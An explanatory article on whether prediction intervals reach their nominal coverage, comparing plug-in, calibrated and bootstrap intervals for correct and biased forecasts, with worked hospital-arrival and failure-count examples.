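# Checking whether prediction intervals reach their nominal coverage: plug-in and bootstrap intervals under perfect, unbiased and biased forecasts

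## What a prediction interval promises and how coverage is counted

A prediction interval is a range that a forecaster expects to contain a future observation with a stated probability, called the interval's nominal coverage. A hospital planner who forecasts 50 arrivals at the emergency department tomorrow might attach an 80% interval of 41 to 59. Such intervals help people plan around uncertain numbers. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, gives the example of a sales manager deciding how much stock to make, who risks storage costs if the firm makes too much and unmet demand if it makes too little. A single forecast figure does not show how large either risk is.

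The stated probability also lets us check the forecast. If the planner issues a long run of 80% intervals, about 80% of the daily arrival figures should fall inside them. The share that does is the empirical coverage. It tends to be lower than the nominal figure, as Chatfield found in the evidence up to the 1990s. Statisticians have done much work to explain the shortfall and to build intervals with coverage closer to nominal.

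Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, classify methods by their coverage probability. Let X be the past data, Y the future observation and PI(X) the interval that the forecaster computes from X. A method is exact if Pr(Y ∈ PI(X)) = 1 − α, where α is 0.2 for an 80% interval. It is conservative if the probability is at least 1 − α, and asymptotically correct if the probability approaches 1 − α as the data set grows. Both X and Y are random, so this probability is average coverage over all the data sets the forecaster might have had. A stricter promise, coverage with stated confidence, concerns the interval computed from the data at hand.

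Prediction intervals are easy to confuse with confidence intervals, and some textbooks use the second name for both. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the long-run mean of daily arrivals. Suppose arrivals follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 7, and 25 days of records average 50. The 80% confidence interval for the mean is 50 ± 1.28 × 7/√25, or 48.2 to 51.8. The 80% prediction interval for tomorrow's arrivals is 50 ± 1.28 × 7 × √(1 + 1/25), or 40.9 to 59.1. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the variation in daily arrivals and the 1/25 for the error in the estimated mean. With 2,500 days of records, the confidence interval shrinks to 49.8 to 50.2, but the prediction interval stays at about 41 to 59 because more records don't reduce the variation in daily arrivals. If a planner used the first confidence interval as a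 forecast range, only about 20% of outcomes would fall inside it.

### Counting hits and misses

The table holds ten invented forecasts of daily arrivals, each with an 80% interval reaching nine either side of the forecast.

| Day | Forecast | 80% interval | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 41–59 | 47 | inside |
| 2 | 52 | 43–61 | 55 | inside |
| 3 | 48 | 39–57 | 60 | miss, above |
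| 4 | 55 | 46–64 | 51 | inside |
| 5 | 61 | 52–70 | 64 | inside |
| 6 | 58 | 49–67 | 67 | inside, on the limit |
| 7 | 45 | 36–54 | 34 | miss, below |
| 8 | 49 | 40–58 | 52 | inside |
| 9 | 53 | 44–62 | 66 | miss, above |
| 10 | 51 | 42–60 | 49 | inside |

Seven of the ten outcomes fell inside, so empirical coverage is 70%, ten percentage points below nominal. This count includes day 6, whose outcome equals one of the limits. The simulation code in freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) counts an outcome as covered only if it lies strictly between the limits, which would reduce coverage here to 60%. The choice hardly matters for quantities measured on a continuous scale, but it can matter for small whole numbers, so the forecaster should settle it before looking at the results.

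Two of the misses fell above the interval and one below. An 80% interval usually leaves 10% on each side, so ten forecasts should produce about one miss on each side. A surplus on one side suggests that the forecasts are too low or too high. The average of forecast minus outcome measures this directly, and *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19 bed occupancy in wards and Intensive Care Units* reports it as "bias" beside its coverage rates. For the ten days above, the bias is −2.3, so the forecasts were a little too low on average.

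A coverage rate does not measure how far outcomes fall outside their intervals. In a worked example from the tutorial *Evaluating a prediction interval*, five of six outcomes fall inside their intervals, which gives 83%, and the sixth lies 57 units below an interval more than 20,000 units wide. Coverage would still be 83% if that outcome had missed by 20,000. The rate also does not penalise width, so an interval from zero to a million arrivals would cover every outcome. The interval score accounts for both miss size and width. It is the interval's width plus, for any miss, 2/α times the distance from the outcome to the nearer limit, and lower is better. Every covered day in the table scores 18. Day 3, which missed by three arrivals, scores 18 + 10 × 3 = 48.

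Overall coverage can also hide uneven performance. Intervals that contain 95% of outcomes in summer and 65% in winter average 80% coverage over equal numbers of days, but they are less reliable for winter planning than that average suggests. Coverage within a given set of circumstances, such as a season or a forecast horizon, is called conditional coverage.

### How precise a coverage rate is

If 80% intervals contain only seven of ten outcomes, that is weak evidence against them, because intervals with exactly 80% coverage would contain seven or fewer about a third of the time. Each forecast scores 1 if its interval contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. If the true coverage is p, each score has variance p(1 − p), and the average of m independent scores has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). When p is 80%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points with 10 forecasts, 5 points with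 60 and 1.3 points with 1,000. With 60 forecasts, observed coverage anywhere from 70% to 90% is within two standard errors of the target.

The same arithmetic applies to published figures. *Predicting Emergency Department Patient Arrivals at Hospitals Using Machine Learning Techniques* reports that 90% intervals for hourly arrivals contained 91.4% of outcomes and 95% intervals contained 94.0%. With roughly 460 independent forecasts, the standard error for a 90% interval's coverage would be 1.4 points, as large as the gap reported here. These are good results, but the gaps are too small to rank one interval above the other.

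The formula's weak assumption is that misses are independent. A flu outbreak can push arrivals above their intervals every day for a week, and those seven misses carry less information than seven unrelated ones. When misses cluster like this, the formula understates the uncertainty in the coverage rate, sometimes by a lot.

### Where forecast errors come from

An interval can only have the right width if the forecaster has allowed for everything that might push the outcome away from the forecast. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a repost of a piece by the statistician Rob Hyndman, lists at least four sources of uncertainty:

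- Chance variation. Even if the true mean is known to be 50, some days bring 43 arrivals and others 58.
- Estimated parameters. The forecaster works out the mean, trend or weekly pattern from a limited record, and a different record would have given different values.
- Choice of model. The forecaster may have assumed a straight-line trend where the true one bends.
- Change in the process. A neighbouring hospital closes, and past arrivals stop being a guide to future ones.

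Other authors give different lists. freerangestats.info splits the choice of model into the choice of a family of models and the choice of settings within that family. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, adds errors in measuring the starting position, a problem in economics because the latest figures are often provisional. Chatfield adds outside variables that the forecaster must predict first, such as the weather in a forecast of electricity demand.

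Parameter error is the easiest of these to account for, and often not the largest. Chatfield judges that it matters mainly for series shorter than about 50 observations, especially when the model has many parameters and the horizon is long, and that uncertainty about the model usually matters more. He cites an exercise by the statistician David Draper on ten econometric models of the oil price, built on data up to 1980. Their forecasts for 1990 often differed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the total predictive variance to uncertainty about the future within the selected model, the only part analysts normally count.

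To build a plug-in interval, the forecaster estimates the parameters and then computes the range as if the estimates were the true values. In the arrivals example, this means dropping the 1/25 from under the square root. A plug-in interval therefore allows for chance variation and nothing else on the list. In *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, a study of a standard family of time-series models, Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997) warn that intervals will be too narrow unless they explicitly allow for parameter uncertainty. *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19 bed occupancy in wards and Intensive Care Units* attributes the low coverage of its ward intervals mostly to leaving out the uncertainty in estimated lengths of stay and predicted arrival rates.

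A bootstrap interval allows for parameter error as well as chance variation. In one version, which Tian and colleagues describe, the forecaster uses the fitted model to generate an artificial data set, re-estimates the parameters from it, and draws an artificial outcome from the original fitted model. Repeating this many times shows how often the artificial outcomes fall within limits based on the re-estimated parameters. If an upper limit that should exceed 90% of outcomes exceeds only 87% of the artificial ones, the forecaster finds the higher nominal level at which the limit does exceed 90% of them and uses that level on the real data.

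Re-estimating the parameters is the essential step. Some writers use "bootstrapping" for a simpler procedure, in which the forecaster simulates possible futures by adding randomly drawn past errors to the forecast. This avoids assuming a normal distribution, but without re-estimation it does not account for parameter error. The full procedure generates its artificial data from the fitted model, so if the model is wrong, the artificial data will be wrong too. Neither a plug-in nor an ordinary bootstrap interval allows for a badly chosen model or a change in the process.

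### Perfect, unbiased and biased forecasts

An interval also depends on the point forecast at its centre. Suppose the true mean is 50 arrivals every day. A perfect forecast equals this mean every day, but actual arrivals still vary around it by chance. An unbiased forecast has errors that average to zero, such as 45 on half the days and 55 on the other half. A biased forecast is too high or too low on average, such as 55 every day.

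An unbiased forecast does not guarantee nominal coverage. If arrivals vary symmetrically around 50, an interval centred on 55 misses as often as one of the same width centred on 45. The unbiased forecast that switches between 45 and 55 therefore gives the same coverage as the biased forecast that stays at 55. The misses split evenly between the two sides of the interval for the unbiased forecast, but fall mostly below it for the biased one.

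The usual prediction interval is the forecast ± z × the standard deviation of the forecast error, with z = 1.28 for 80%. It is symmetric about the forecast and so, as Chatfield points out, effectively assumes that the forecast is unbiased. But a biased point forecast can still come with an interval that has the right coverage. Suppose the logarithm of a product's sales is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and median sales are 100 units. A forecaster who works in logarithms and converts back will forecast 100, which is biased low because mean sales are about 113. The converted 80% interval, about 53 to 190, still has its 80% probability, because converting the limits does not change which outcomes lie between them.

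### Keeping test data apart

Counting coverage this way assumes that the forecaster built the intervals without using the outcomes. Fitting a model brings it close to the training data, so its errors there are smaller than its errors on new data. Chatfield reports an experiment with neural networks on an airline data set. The standard deviation of one-step-ahead errors was typically about twice as large on the test data as on the training data, and the ratio was larger for complicated models that had fitted the training data better. If errors are normal and their standard deviation is twice as large on new data as on the training data, an interval that covers 80% of the training data will contain about 48% of new outcomes.

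The remedy is to count coverage on a test set that was not used to fit the model. The simplest arrangement, a fixed origin, splits the series once. With 360 days of arrivals, the planner fits the model to the first 300 and forecasts the remaining 60 at once. This gives only one forecast at each horizon, which is too few to judge coverage at any of them. The result also depends on a single stretch of history. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, notes that an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor model look better than a more suitable one.

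Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the exercise from many starting points. The planner fits the model to days 1 to 300, issues an interval for day 301 and records whether the outcome fell inside. The planner then adds day 301 to the training data, refits the model and issues an interval for day 302, continuing to day 360. This gives 60 one-day-ahead intervals, each issued before its outcome entered the training data. If the misses are independent, the standard error of the estimated coverage is about 5 percentage points. The training period can grow at each step (an expanding window) or drop its oldest day as it gains a new one (a rolling window). A rolling window suits a process that drifts. The planner would count coverage separately for forecasts a week ahead, and because the weeks overlap, one unusual period can cause several misses in a row.

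Test data can still affect the fitting. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, call this data leakage and warn that it happens more easily in forecasting than in most machine-learning tasks. Smoothing or rescaling the whole series before splitting it lets later values influence earlier ones, as does shuffling the days at random into training and test sets. Hewamalage and colleagues nevertheless accept shuffling for models that predict only from a fixed number of recent values, provided the errors show no remaining correlation.

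Models pretrained on large collections of data are also harder to test, because the test series may have been in their training data. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) uses the term parametric leakage for benchmark data that are embedded in a model's weights, so that cleaning the data set afterwards cannot remove them. Hiding later dates from such a model reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. The safest test uses outcomes that occurred after training stopped.

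## Mathematical results when the model is right

Even with the right model and separate test data, a plug-in interval can miss nominal coverage because the estimated parameters differ from the true ones. For normally distributed data, we can calculate the shortfall exactly.

### Ten observations from a normal distribution

Suppose the hospital planner has only ten days of arrivals, and the daily figures are independent draws from a normal distribution whose mean μ and standard deviation σ are unknown. The planner estimates them by the sample mean X̄ = 50 and the sample standard deviation s = 7. The plug-in 80% interval is X̄ ± 1.28s, or 41.0 to 59.0. Its coverage would be exactly 80% if μ and σ were 50 and 7.

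They almost certainly aren't. As in the earlier example with a known standard deviation, the forecast error Y − X̄ has a standard deviation of σ√(1 + 1/n). Dividing the forecast error by an estimate of this standard deviation gives

T = (Y − X̄) / (s√(1 + 1/n)).

T follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, whatever the values of μ and σ. This distribution is bell-shaped like the normal but has heavier tails, because s varies from sample to sample and a small s makes T large. *Constructing Prediction Intervals Using the Likelihood Ratio Statistic* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2021) derives the same statistic from a hypothesis test. The prediction interval is then every value of Y for which a t-test would not reject the hypothesis that Y has the same mean as the past data.

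The plug-in interval contains the outcome when Y is within 1.28s of X̄, or equivalently when T is within 1.28/√1.1 = 1.22 of zero. T has a t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, so the nominal 80% interval covers the outcome 74.7% of the time. To get exactly 80%, the planner replaces 1.28 with the 90th percentile of the t distribution, 1.383, and multiplies by the omitted factor √1.1. This gives X̄ ± 1.45s, or 39.8 to 60.2, which is about 13% wider than the plug-in interval.

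| Nominal coverage | Plug-in half-width | Plug-in coverage | Exact half-width | Nominal level that gives the exact half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.28s | 74.7% | 1.45s | 85.3% |
| 90% | 1.64s | 84.9% | 1.92s | 94.5% |
| 95% | 1.96s | 90.6% | 2.37s | 98.2% |

The last column shows how far the planner would have to raise the nominal level of a plug-in interval to get the coverage in the first column. For true coverage of 80%, the planner would need to set the nominal level to 85.3%.

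Most of the shortfall comes from estimating the standard deviation. If the planner knew σ and had to estimate only the mean, the plug-in 80% interval would cover 77.8%, a loss of 2.2 points. Estimating σ as well lowers coverage by another 3.1 points. This happens even though s² is an unbiased estimate of σ², meaning that its errors average to zero over many samples, because an interval that is too narrow loses more coverage than an equally over-wide interval gains. With the centre in the right place, an 80% interval covers 69.5% if the standard deviation used is 20% too small and 87.6% if it is 20% too large, which averages to 78.5%.

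Coverage also depends on how the standard deviation is estimated. The figures above use the usual sample standard deviation s, which divides the sum of squares by n − 1. Maximum likelihood, the default method for many models, divides by n and gives a slightly smaller estimate, with which the 80% interval has only 72.4% coverage.

### How quickly the error shrinks

For the normal plug-in interval, the coverage shortfall is approximately zφ(z)(z² + 3)/(2n), where φ is the standard normal density and n is the number of observations. For an 80% interval, z is 1.28 and the shortfall is about 0.52/n. This approximation gives 5.2 percentage points with 10 observations (the exact value is 5.3), about 1 point with 50, and half a point with 100.

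The same rate holds far beyond the normal distribution. Tian and colleagues trace the result to work by David Cox in 1975, Rudolf Beran in 1990 and Peter Hall, Liang Peng and Nader Tajvidi in 1999, and they give a short derivation. Consider an upper limit that should exceed the outcome with probability 1 − α, and suppose for simplicity that the model has one parameter, θ. The forecaster computes the limit from an estimate θ̂. Let κ(θ̂) be the true probability that the outcome falls below that limit. If the estimate is perfect, κ(θ) = 1 − α. If it is slightly off, a Taylor expansion gives

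κ(θ̂) ≈ 1 − α + (θ̂ − θ)κ′(θ) + ½(θ̂ − θ)²κ″(θ).

Averaged over data sets, θ̂ − θ is the bias of the estimate and (θ̂ − θ)² is roughly its variance. For standard estimators both are proportional to 1/n. If the bias is a/n and the variance b/n, average coverage is 1 − α + c/n plus smaller terms, with c = aκ′ + bκ″/2. The κ″ term comes from the same curvature that made errors in s reduce average coverage above, and it remains even when the estimate is unbiased.

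The derivation assumes that the model is correct, that its coverage changes smoothly with the parameters, and that the estimate's bias and variance shrink like 1/n. It also assumes that the quantity to be predicted is continuous and that its distribution stays fixed as the data set grows. Under these conditions c can have either sign, so plug-in intervals usually under-cover, but not always.

c also depends on how many parameters the forecaster estimates. In a linear regression, the 1/n under the square root becomes a term that averages p/n over the data points, where p is the number of coefficients. With 100 observations and 20 coefficients, that average is 0.2, compared with 0.01 when the forecaster estimates only a mean. Even if the forecaster knew σ, a plug-in 80% interval for the 20-coefficient model would cover only about 76% of outcomes at a point where the term equals this average.

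*Prediction and asymptotics* (Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox, 1996) describes one remedy, which is to work out c, estimate the coverage error from the formula, and shift the nominal level by the same amount in the opposite direction. For the ten days of arrivals, the planner would add 5.2 points and ask for an 85.2% interval, which covers 79.9%. The paper also notes that the correction is sometimes too small to be worth making. The formula for c can be long and, as Tian and colleagues point out, usually has no closed form, but the bootstrap avoids this algebra by using simulation instead.

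### Bootstrap constructions

Beran proposed the bootstrap outlined earlier, which calibrates the nominal level. For the upper limit of the planner's 80% interval, which should exceed 90% of outcomes, the steps are:

1. Fit the model to the real data. Here this gives a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 7.
2. Draw ten artificial days from the fitted distribution and re-estimate both parameters from them. Suppose the new estimates are 52 and 5.6.
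3. Draw one artificial outcome from the original fitted distribution, say 60 arrivals.
4. Find the probability of an outcome no higher than this under the re-estimated distribution. An outcome of 60 is 8/5.6 = 1.43 standard deviations above 52, so the probability is 0.92. Call it u.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. If parameter error did no harm, the values of u would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 90% of them would fall below 0.90. In this example only 87.4% do. To take in 90% of the values, the planner has to go up to 0.927.
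6. Return to the real data and use the 92.7th percentile of the fitted distribution as the upper limit. This is 50 + 1.45 × 7 = 60.2.

The lower limit moves out to the 7.3rd percentile in the same way. The two limits contain 85.3% of the fitted distribution, so calibration gives the nominal level in the table without using the t distribution. The simulation adds a small error. With 5,000 repetitions, the standard error of the calibrated limit's coverage is about 0.4 percentage points.

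Beran proved that, under regularity conditions, calibration reduces the average coverage error from order 1/n to order 1/n², so that doubling the data cuts the error to a quarter instead of a half. Hall, Peng and Tajvidi (1999), in *On prediction intervals based on predictive likelihood or bootstrap methods*, compared plug-in intervals with a more elaborate alternative, predictive likelihood, which removes the unknown parameters from the joint likelihood of the data and the future outcome. Both types of interval have an error of order 1/n, and the plug-in interval does better in some cases of practical importance. Calibrating either type improves its accuracy by an order of magnitude, so they favour the calibrated plug-in interval because it is simpler.

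Another bootstrap method averages predictive distributions. The forecaster draws artificial data sets and re-estimates the parameters as before, then computes the distribution of tomorrow's arrivals implied by each set of estimates. One bootstrap sample gives a normal distribution with mean 52 and standard deviation 5.6, and another gives one with mean 49 and standard deviation 7.9. The forecaster averages the distributions from all the samples and uses the 10th and 90th percentiles of the result as the interval's endpoints. Tian and colleagues call this the direct bootstrap and show that its coverage error is still of order 1/n, the same as for the plug-in interval.

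In the arrivals example, the direct bootstrap interval has 75.6% coverage, barely better than with no correction. The method allows for error in the mean but corrects the standard deviation in the wrong direction. The bootstrap sample with a standard deviation of 5.6 came from a distribution with a standard deviation of 7, so it underestimated that standard deviation by 20%. If the real sample's standard deviation is also 20% too low, the true value is 7/0.8 = 8.75, but the direct bootstrap uses 5.6.

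Bootstrapping a pivotal quantity corrects this. A pivotal quantity, such as T above, is a combination of data and outcome whose distribution does not depend on the unknown parameters. For each bootstrap sample, with mean X̄* and standard deviation s*, the forecaster draws an artificial outcome Y* and computes (Y* − X̄*)/s*. The 10th and 90th percentiles of these ratios, multiplied by the real s and added to the real X̄, give the limits. Because the ratio's distribution is the same whatever the parameters, simulating from estimated parameters still reproduces the t distribution, apart from random error.

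Tian and colleagues show that averaging gives the same interval if the forecaster first converts each bootstrap estimate into the parameter values it implies. The converted standard deviation is s × s/s*, or 8.75 in the example, and the converted mean is X̄ + s(X̄ − X̄*)/s*, or 47.5. They call this the GPQ bootstrap, after "generalized pivotal quantity". Its coverage is exact for location-scale families, in which the parameters only shift and stretch a fixed shape, and for families that take this form after a log transformation. These include the normal, lognormal and Weibull distributions. The data must be complete or collected until a preset number of failures has occurred. Calibration produces the same interval, so it is exact in the same cases.

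Without the division by s*, the interval covers too little. Zhang and Politis (2020), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees*, describe a widely used bootstrap for regression that omits this division. The forecaster builds artificial data by adding randomly drawn residuals to the fitted values, re-estimates the coefficients, and records the error in forecasting an artificial outcome. The half-width of an 80% interval is the 80th percentile of the absolute errors. This accounts for error in the estimated coefficients but not in the estimated spread of the residuals. A version that draws normal errors would cover 76.8% in the arrivals example. Drawing real residuals lowers coverage slightly more, because a fitted model lies closer to its own data than the true model does. One variant therefore draws from leave-one-out residuals,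 the errors in predicting each observation from a model fitted to the others.

| Method | Coverage of the 80% interval with n = 10 | Error in average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 74.7% | order 1/n |
| Direct bootstrap | 75.6% | order 1/n |
| Bootstrap of undivided forecast errors | 76.8% | order 1/n in this example |
| Calibration | 80% | order 1/n² in general, none in this example |
| Bootstrap of a pivotal quantity | 80% | none for location-scale families with complete data |

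The coverage figures assume unlimited bootstrap repetitions. They show that a reader cannot tell from the word "bootstrap" alone how much parameter error an interval allows for, which matters for the hospital study discussed later.

These results carry over to more complicated models with some loss of precision. In *A note on simultaneous calibrated prediction intervals for time series*, Fonseca, Giummolè and Vidoni consider limits meant to hold for several future values at once, such as every day of the coming week. Plug-in limits again have an error of order 1/n in their joint coverage. Calibration makes this error smaller than order 1/n, plus any simulation error. For estimates for small areas or groups, *Parametric bootstrap approximation to the distribution of EBLUP and related prediction intervals* (2008) recommends starting from an accurate interval and calibrating it little or not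 at all, rather than heavily calibrating a poor one.

### When more data do not help

In the cases so far, the effect of parameter error on coverage has faded as the data set grew. Tian, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting the Number of Future Events*, found a common problem where it does not. A manufacturer puts a large batch of units into service, sees some fail, and wants to predict how many of the survivors will fail in the next period. The coverage of plug-in intervals for this number does not approach the nominal level, however large the batch is.

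A simplified case shows why plug-in intervals can cover too few outcomes even when the model is right. Suppose failures are rare and occur at a constant rate, and 100 units failed last year. The natural forecast for next year is also 100. If 100 were the true expected number, next year's count would vary around it with a standard deviation of √100 = 10, so the plug-in 80% interval is about 100 ± 12.8. But last year's count also varied by chance, with the same standard deviation. The difference between the two counts therefore has a standard deviation of about √200 = 14.1, so the interval covers only about 64% of outcomes.

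If the batch is ten times larger, about 1,000 units fail each year, and the forecaster knows the failure rate much more precisely in relative terms. Coverage is still about 64%, because the plug-in interval of 1,000 ± 40.5 is based on a standard deviation of 31.6, while the true standard deviation of the forecast error is 44.7. When the planner predicts a single day's arrivals, extra data reduce the parameter error while the chance variation stays the same size. With failure counts, a larger batch also means more units to predict. The error in the estimated failure probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the forecaster multiplies that probability by a number of survivors that grows in proportion to n. The resulting error in the forecast count grows in proportion to √n, as does the chance variation.

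Tian and colleagues prove this for a general lifetime distribution. If r of n units have failed, the future count follows a binomial distribution with n − r trials and failure probability p, where p is the chance that a surviving unit fails in the forecast period. Let v be the limiting ratio of two variances in the forecast count: the part due to error in the estimate of p, divided by the part due to chance. As n grows, the coverage of a plug-in upper limit with nominal level 1 − α approaches

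Φ(z / √(1 + v)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is its 1 − α quantile. (They write this as an integral, which simplifies to the expression here.) The lower limit behaves the same way. In the simplified example v is 1, and a 95% limit covers about 88%. If v is very large, each limit's coverage approaches 50% whatever the nominal level, and the coverage of the interval between them falls towards zero.

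The usual 1/n result does not apply because the problem is not what Tian and colleagues call regular. In a regular problem, the estimated distribution of the outcome converges to the true one as the data accumulate. Here the two distributions continue to differ by a random amount. Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox had set aside the broader case where the data and the quantity to be predicted both carry large and comparable amounts of information. A hospital faces a similar problem when it predicts next year's total arrivals from last year's total, but not when it forecasts arrivals for single days.

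The bootstrap solves this problem. Tian and colleagues prove that the coverage of intervals from calibration, the direct bootstrap and the GPQ bootstrap approaches the nominal level as n grows. They apply these methods to three sets of records, with the results below. Each range is a 90% interval, running from a 95% lower limit to a 95% upper limit.

| Units | Failures so far | Plug-in | Direct bootstrap | GPQ bootstrap | Calibration |
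|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 units of a product, next 12 months | 80 | 23–42 | 20–47 | 20–47 | 20–46 |
| 20,000 steam-generator tubes, next 7 years | 8 | 138–180 | 28–4,343 | 23–1,890 | not computable |
| 1,703 aircraft-engine bearing cages, next 300 hours of service | 6 | 2–9 | 1–12 | 1–20 | 1–12 |

For the 10,000 units, the bootstrap intervals are about 40% wider than the plug-in interval, even though 80 failures might seem like enough. This difference suggests that v is close to 1. If so, the true coverage of the 90% plug-in interval is only about 75%.

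The steam-generator tubes are an example of few failures and a forecast that reaches far beyond the records. Eight cracks in three years give very little information about how many to expect by year ten, yet the plug-in interval of 138 to 180 reflects almost none of that uncertainty. The bootstrap upper limits are so high that Tian and colleagues value them mainly as a warning of huge uncertainty. Calibration failed because it required percentiles too close to 0% and 100% to compute reliably.

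Direct averaging works well in this problem, although it did little for the ten days of arrivals. In large samples, the uncertainty that matters is in a single probability, p, and the bootstrap estimates vary around p̂ about as much as p̂ varies around p. Calibration can be less accurate here because it also simulates the number of surviving units, which the forecaster already knows.

### Average coverage and coverage with stated confidence

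An exact interval has the right coverage on average, but the interval from any one data set can cover much less or much more. For ten days of arrivals, the exact 80% interval is X̄ ± 1.45s. In 5% of samples, s is below 0.61σ and the interval covers at most 62% of future outcomes. In another 5%, s is above 1.37σ, and the interval covers 95% or more if the sample mean is about right. Only about 56% of samples produce an interval that covers at least 80%.

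In the simpler case where the forecaster knows σ, Zhang and Politis show that coverage depends only on how far the estimated mean is from the true one. Coverage reaches the nominal level when that error is less than about one standard error, which happens for about 68% of data sets. For the regression bootstrap without division, they prove that the share of data sets whose coverage reaches the nominal level approaches 50% in large samples. In a simulation with 100 observations, that share was only 24% for 95% intervals.

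In principle, a method could cover every outcome for 80% of data sets and none for the other 20%, and its average coverage would still be exactly 80%. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) examines this risk for methods that make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. In its worst case, a non-negligible share of training sets yields 0% coverage even though average coverage is at the nominal level. A stricter alternative is coverage with a stated confidence, which machine-learning researchers call a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. Statisticians have long called such intervals tolerance intervals.

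To promise at least 80% coverage with 95% confidence, the planner must guard against an unusually small s. Dividing the half-width for a known standard deviation, 1.28 × √1.1, by 0.61 gives roughly 2.2. A more careful calculation that also accounts for the varying error in the mean gives about 2.22. The interval is therefore 50 ± 2.22 × 7, or 34.5 to 65.5. It is about 50% wider than the exact 80% interval, and its average coverage is about 94%.

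This over-coverage follows from the guarantee that coverage will be above 80% for all but the lowest 5% of data sets. Because coverage varies between data sets, most of them will have coverage well above 80%. The guarantee alone ensures an average of only 95% × 80% = 76%, but an average that low would require coverage to be very uneven across data sets. A tester who expected 80% and found 94% might call the interval too wide, even though it works as intended.

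The excess shrinks as the data accumulate. With 100 days of arrivals, an interval with the same guarantee has average coverage of about 85%. Less extra width is needed if the forecaster knows σ. Zhang and Politis show that the extra width is then of order 1/n. When σ is unknown, it is of order 1/√n because the error in s shrinks at that rate. In the earlier example with 25 days of records and a known standard deviation of 7, the exact 80% interval ran from 40.9 to 59.1. Guaranteeing 80% coverage with 95% confidence widens it only to 40.3 to 59.7 and raises average coverage to about 82%.

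Bootstrapping cannot remove the variation in coverage between data sets. Beran (1992), in *Controlling Conditional Coverage Probability in Prediction*, showed that in sufficiently regular problems a forecaster can make the error in average coverage shrink as fast as any power of 1/n. But the coverage given the data at hand usually converges to the nominal level no faster than 1/√n. Calibration can correct intervals that are too narrow on average across samples, but the planner can't use it to detect whether a particular sample has given too small a standard deviation.

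Statisticians disagree about which kind of coverage should be the standard. Zhang and Politis argue that forecasters should care about coverage given the data, because they have already seen their data when they issue an interval. Tian and colleagues judge methods by average coverage, because it is a fixed property of a method, while coverage given the data changes with every sample. The better choice depends partly on how the forecaster will use the interval. If a planner refits the model and issues a new interval every day, some of the variation in coverage will average out, although successive fits share most of their data. An engineer who sets one pair of limits from a single sample and applies them to thousands of future parts has more reason to accept the wider interval, because the variation doesn't average out.

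## Mathematical results when the forecast is biased

The bootstrap corrections described so far assume that the fitted model is right, so the forecast differs from the outcome only because of chance variation and parameter error. A biased forecast also centers the interval on the wrong value. The loss of coverage depends on the size of the bias relative to the chance variation.

### Coverage of an off-centre interval

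Suppose the outcome Y is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. To isolate the effect of bias, suppose also that the forecaster knows σ exactly but forecasts μ + bσ instead of μ, so that b is the bias in standard deviations. The interval is μ + bσ ± zσ. It contains the outcome when (Y − μ)/σ, which has a standard normal distribution, lies between b − z and b + z. By the symmetry of the normal distribution, the probability of this is

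Φ(z − b) − Φ(−z − b).

The course notes *Bias and Coverage* derive the same formula for confidence intervals. The table applies it to forecasts that are too high. If the forecast is too low, coverage is the same and the values in the last two columns swap.

| Bias b | Coverage of 80% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Outcomes below the 80% interval | Outcomes above the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
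| 0 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.25 | 78.6% | 88.9% | 15.1% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 74.5% | 85.8% | 21.7% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 73.6% | 38.9% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 23.6% | 36.1% | 76.4% | under 0.1% |

For daily arrivals with a standard deviation of 7, a bias of one standard deviation means forecasting 57 when the true mean is 50. The 80% interval then runs from 48 to 66 and contains 60% of outcomes. The formula also applies to the earlier unbiased forecast, which switches between 45 and 55. That forecast is always off by 5/7 of a standard deviation, so its 80% intervals cover 69% of outcomes.

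A small bias b barely affects coverage. When an interval shifts slightly to one side, it loses some probability at one end and gains almost as much at the other. The terms proportional to b therefore cancel in a Taylor expansion, and the loss of coverage is approximately b²zφ(z), or 0.225b² for an 80% interval and 0.170b² for a 90% interval. A bias of 0.1 lowers the coverage of an 80% interval by about 0.2 percentage points, and doubling a small bias roughly quadruples the loss. At b = 0.5, the 80% interval loses 5.5 points. The plug-in interval loses about as much when the planner estimates the mean and standard deviation from ten days of records, so a coverage rate of 75% could come from either the bias or the short record.

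### Misses on one side

A small bias is much easier to detect from the direction of the misses than from the loss of coverage. For small b, the share of outcomes below the interval exceeds the share above it by about 2bφ(z), or 0.35b for an 80% interval, while the loss of coverage is proportional to b².

A bias of 0.25, which is less than two arrivals a day, lowers coverage by only 1.4 points. A tester would need about 3,300 independent forecasts for that shortfall to equal two standard errors. The difference between the miss rates above and below the interval is 8.8 points, which equals two standard errors after about 100 forecasts. If the tester also has the point forecasts, the average of forecast minus outcome reaches two standard errors after only 64 forecasts.

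*Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) therefore includes the balance of misses in its definition of calibration. For continuous outcomes, a central 80% interval must have a 10% chance of a miss on each side, not just a 20% chance in total.

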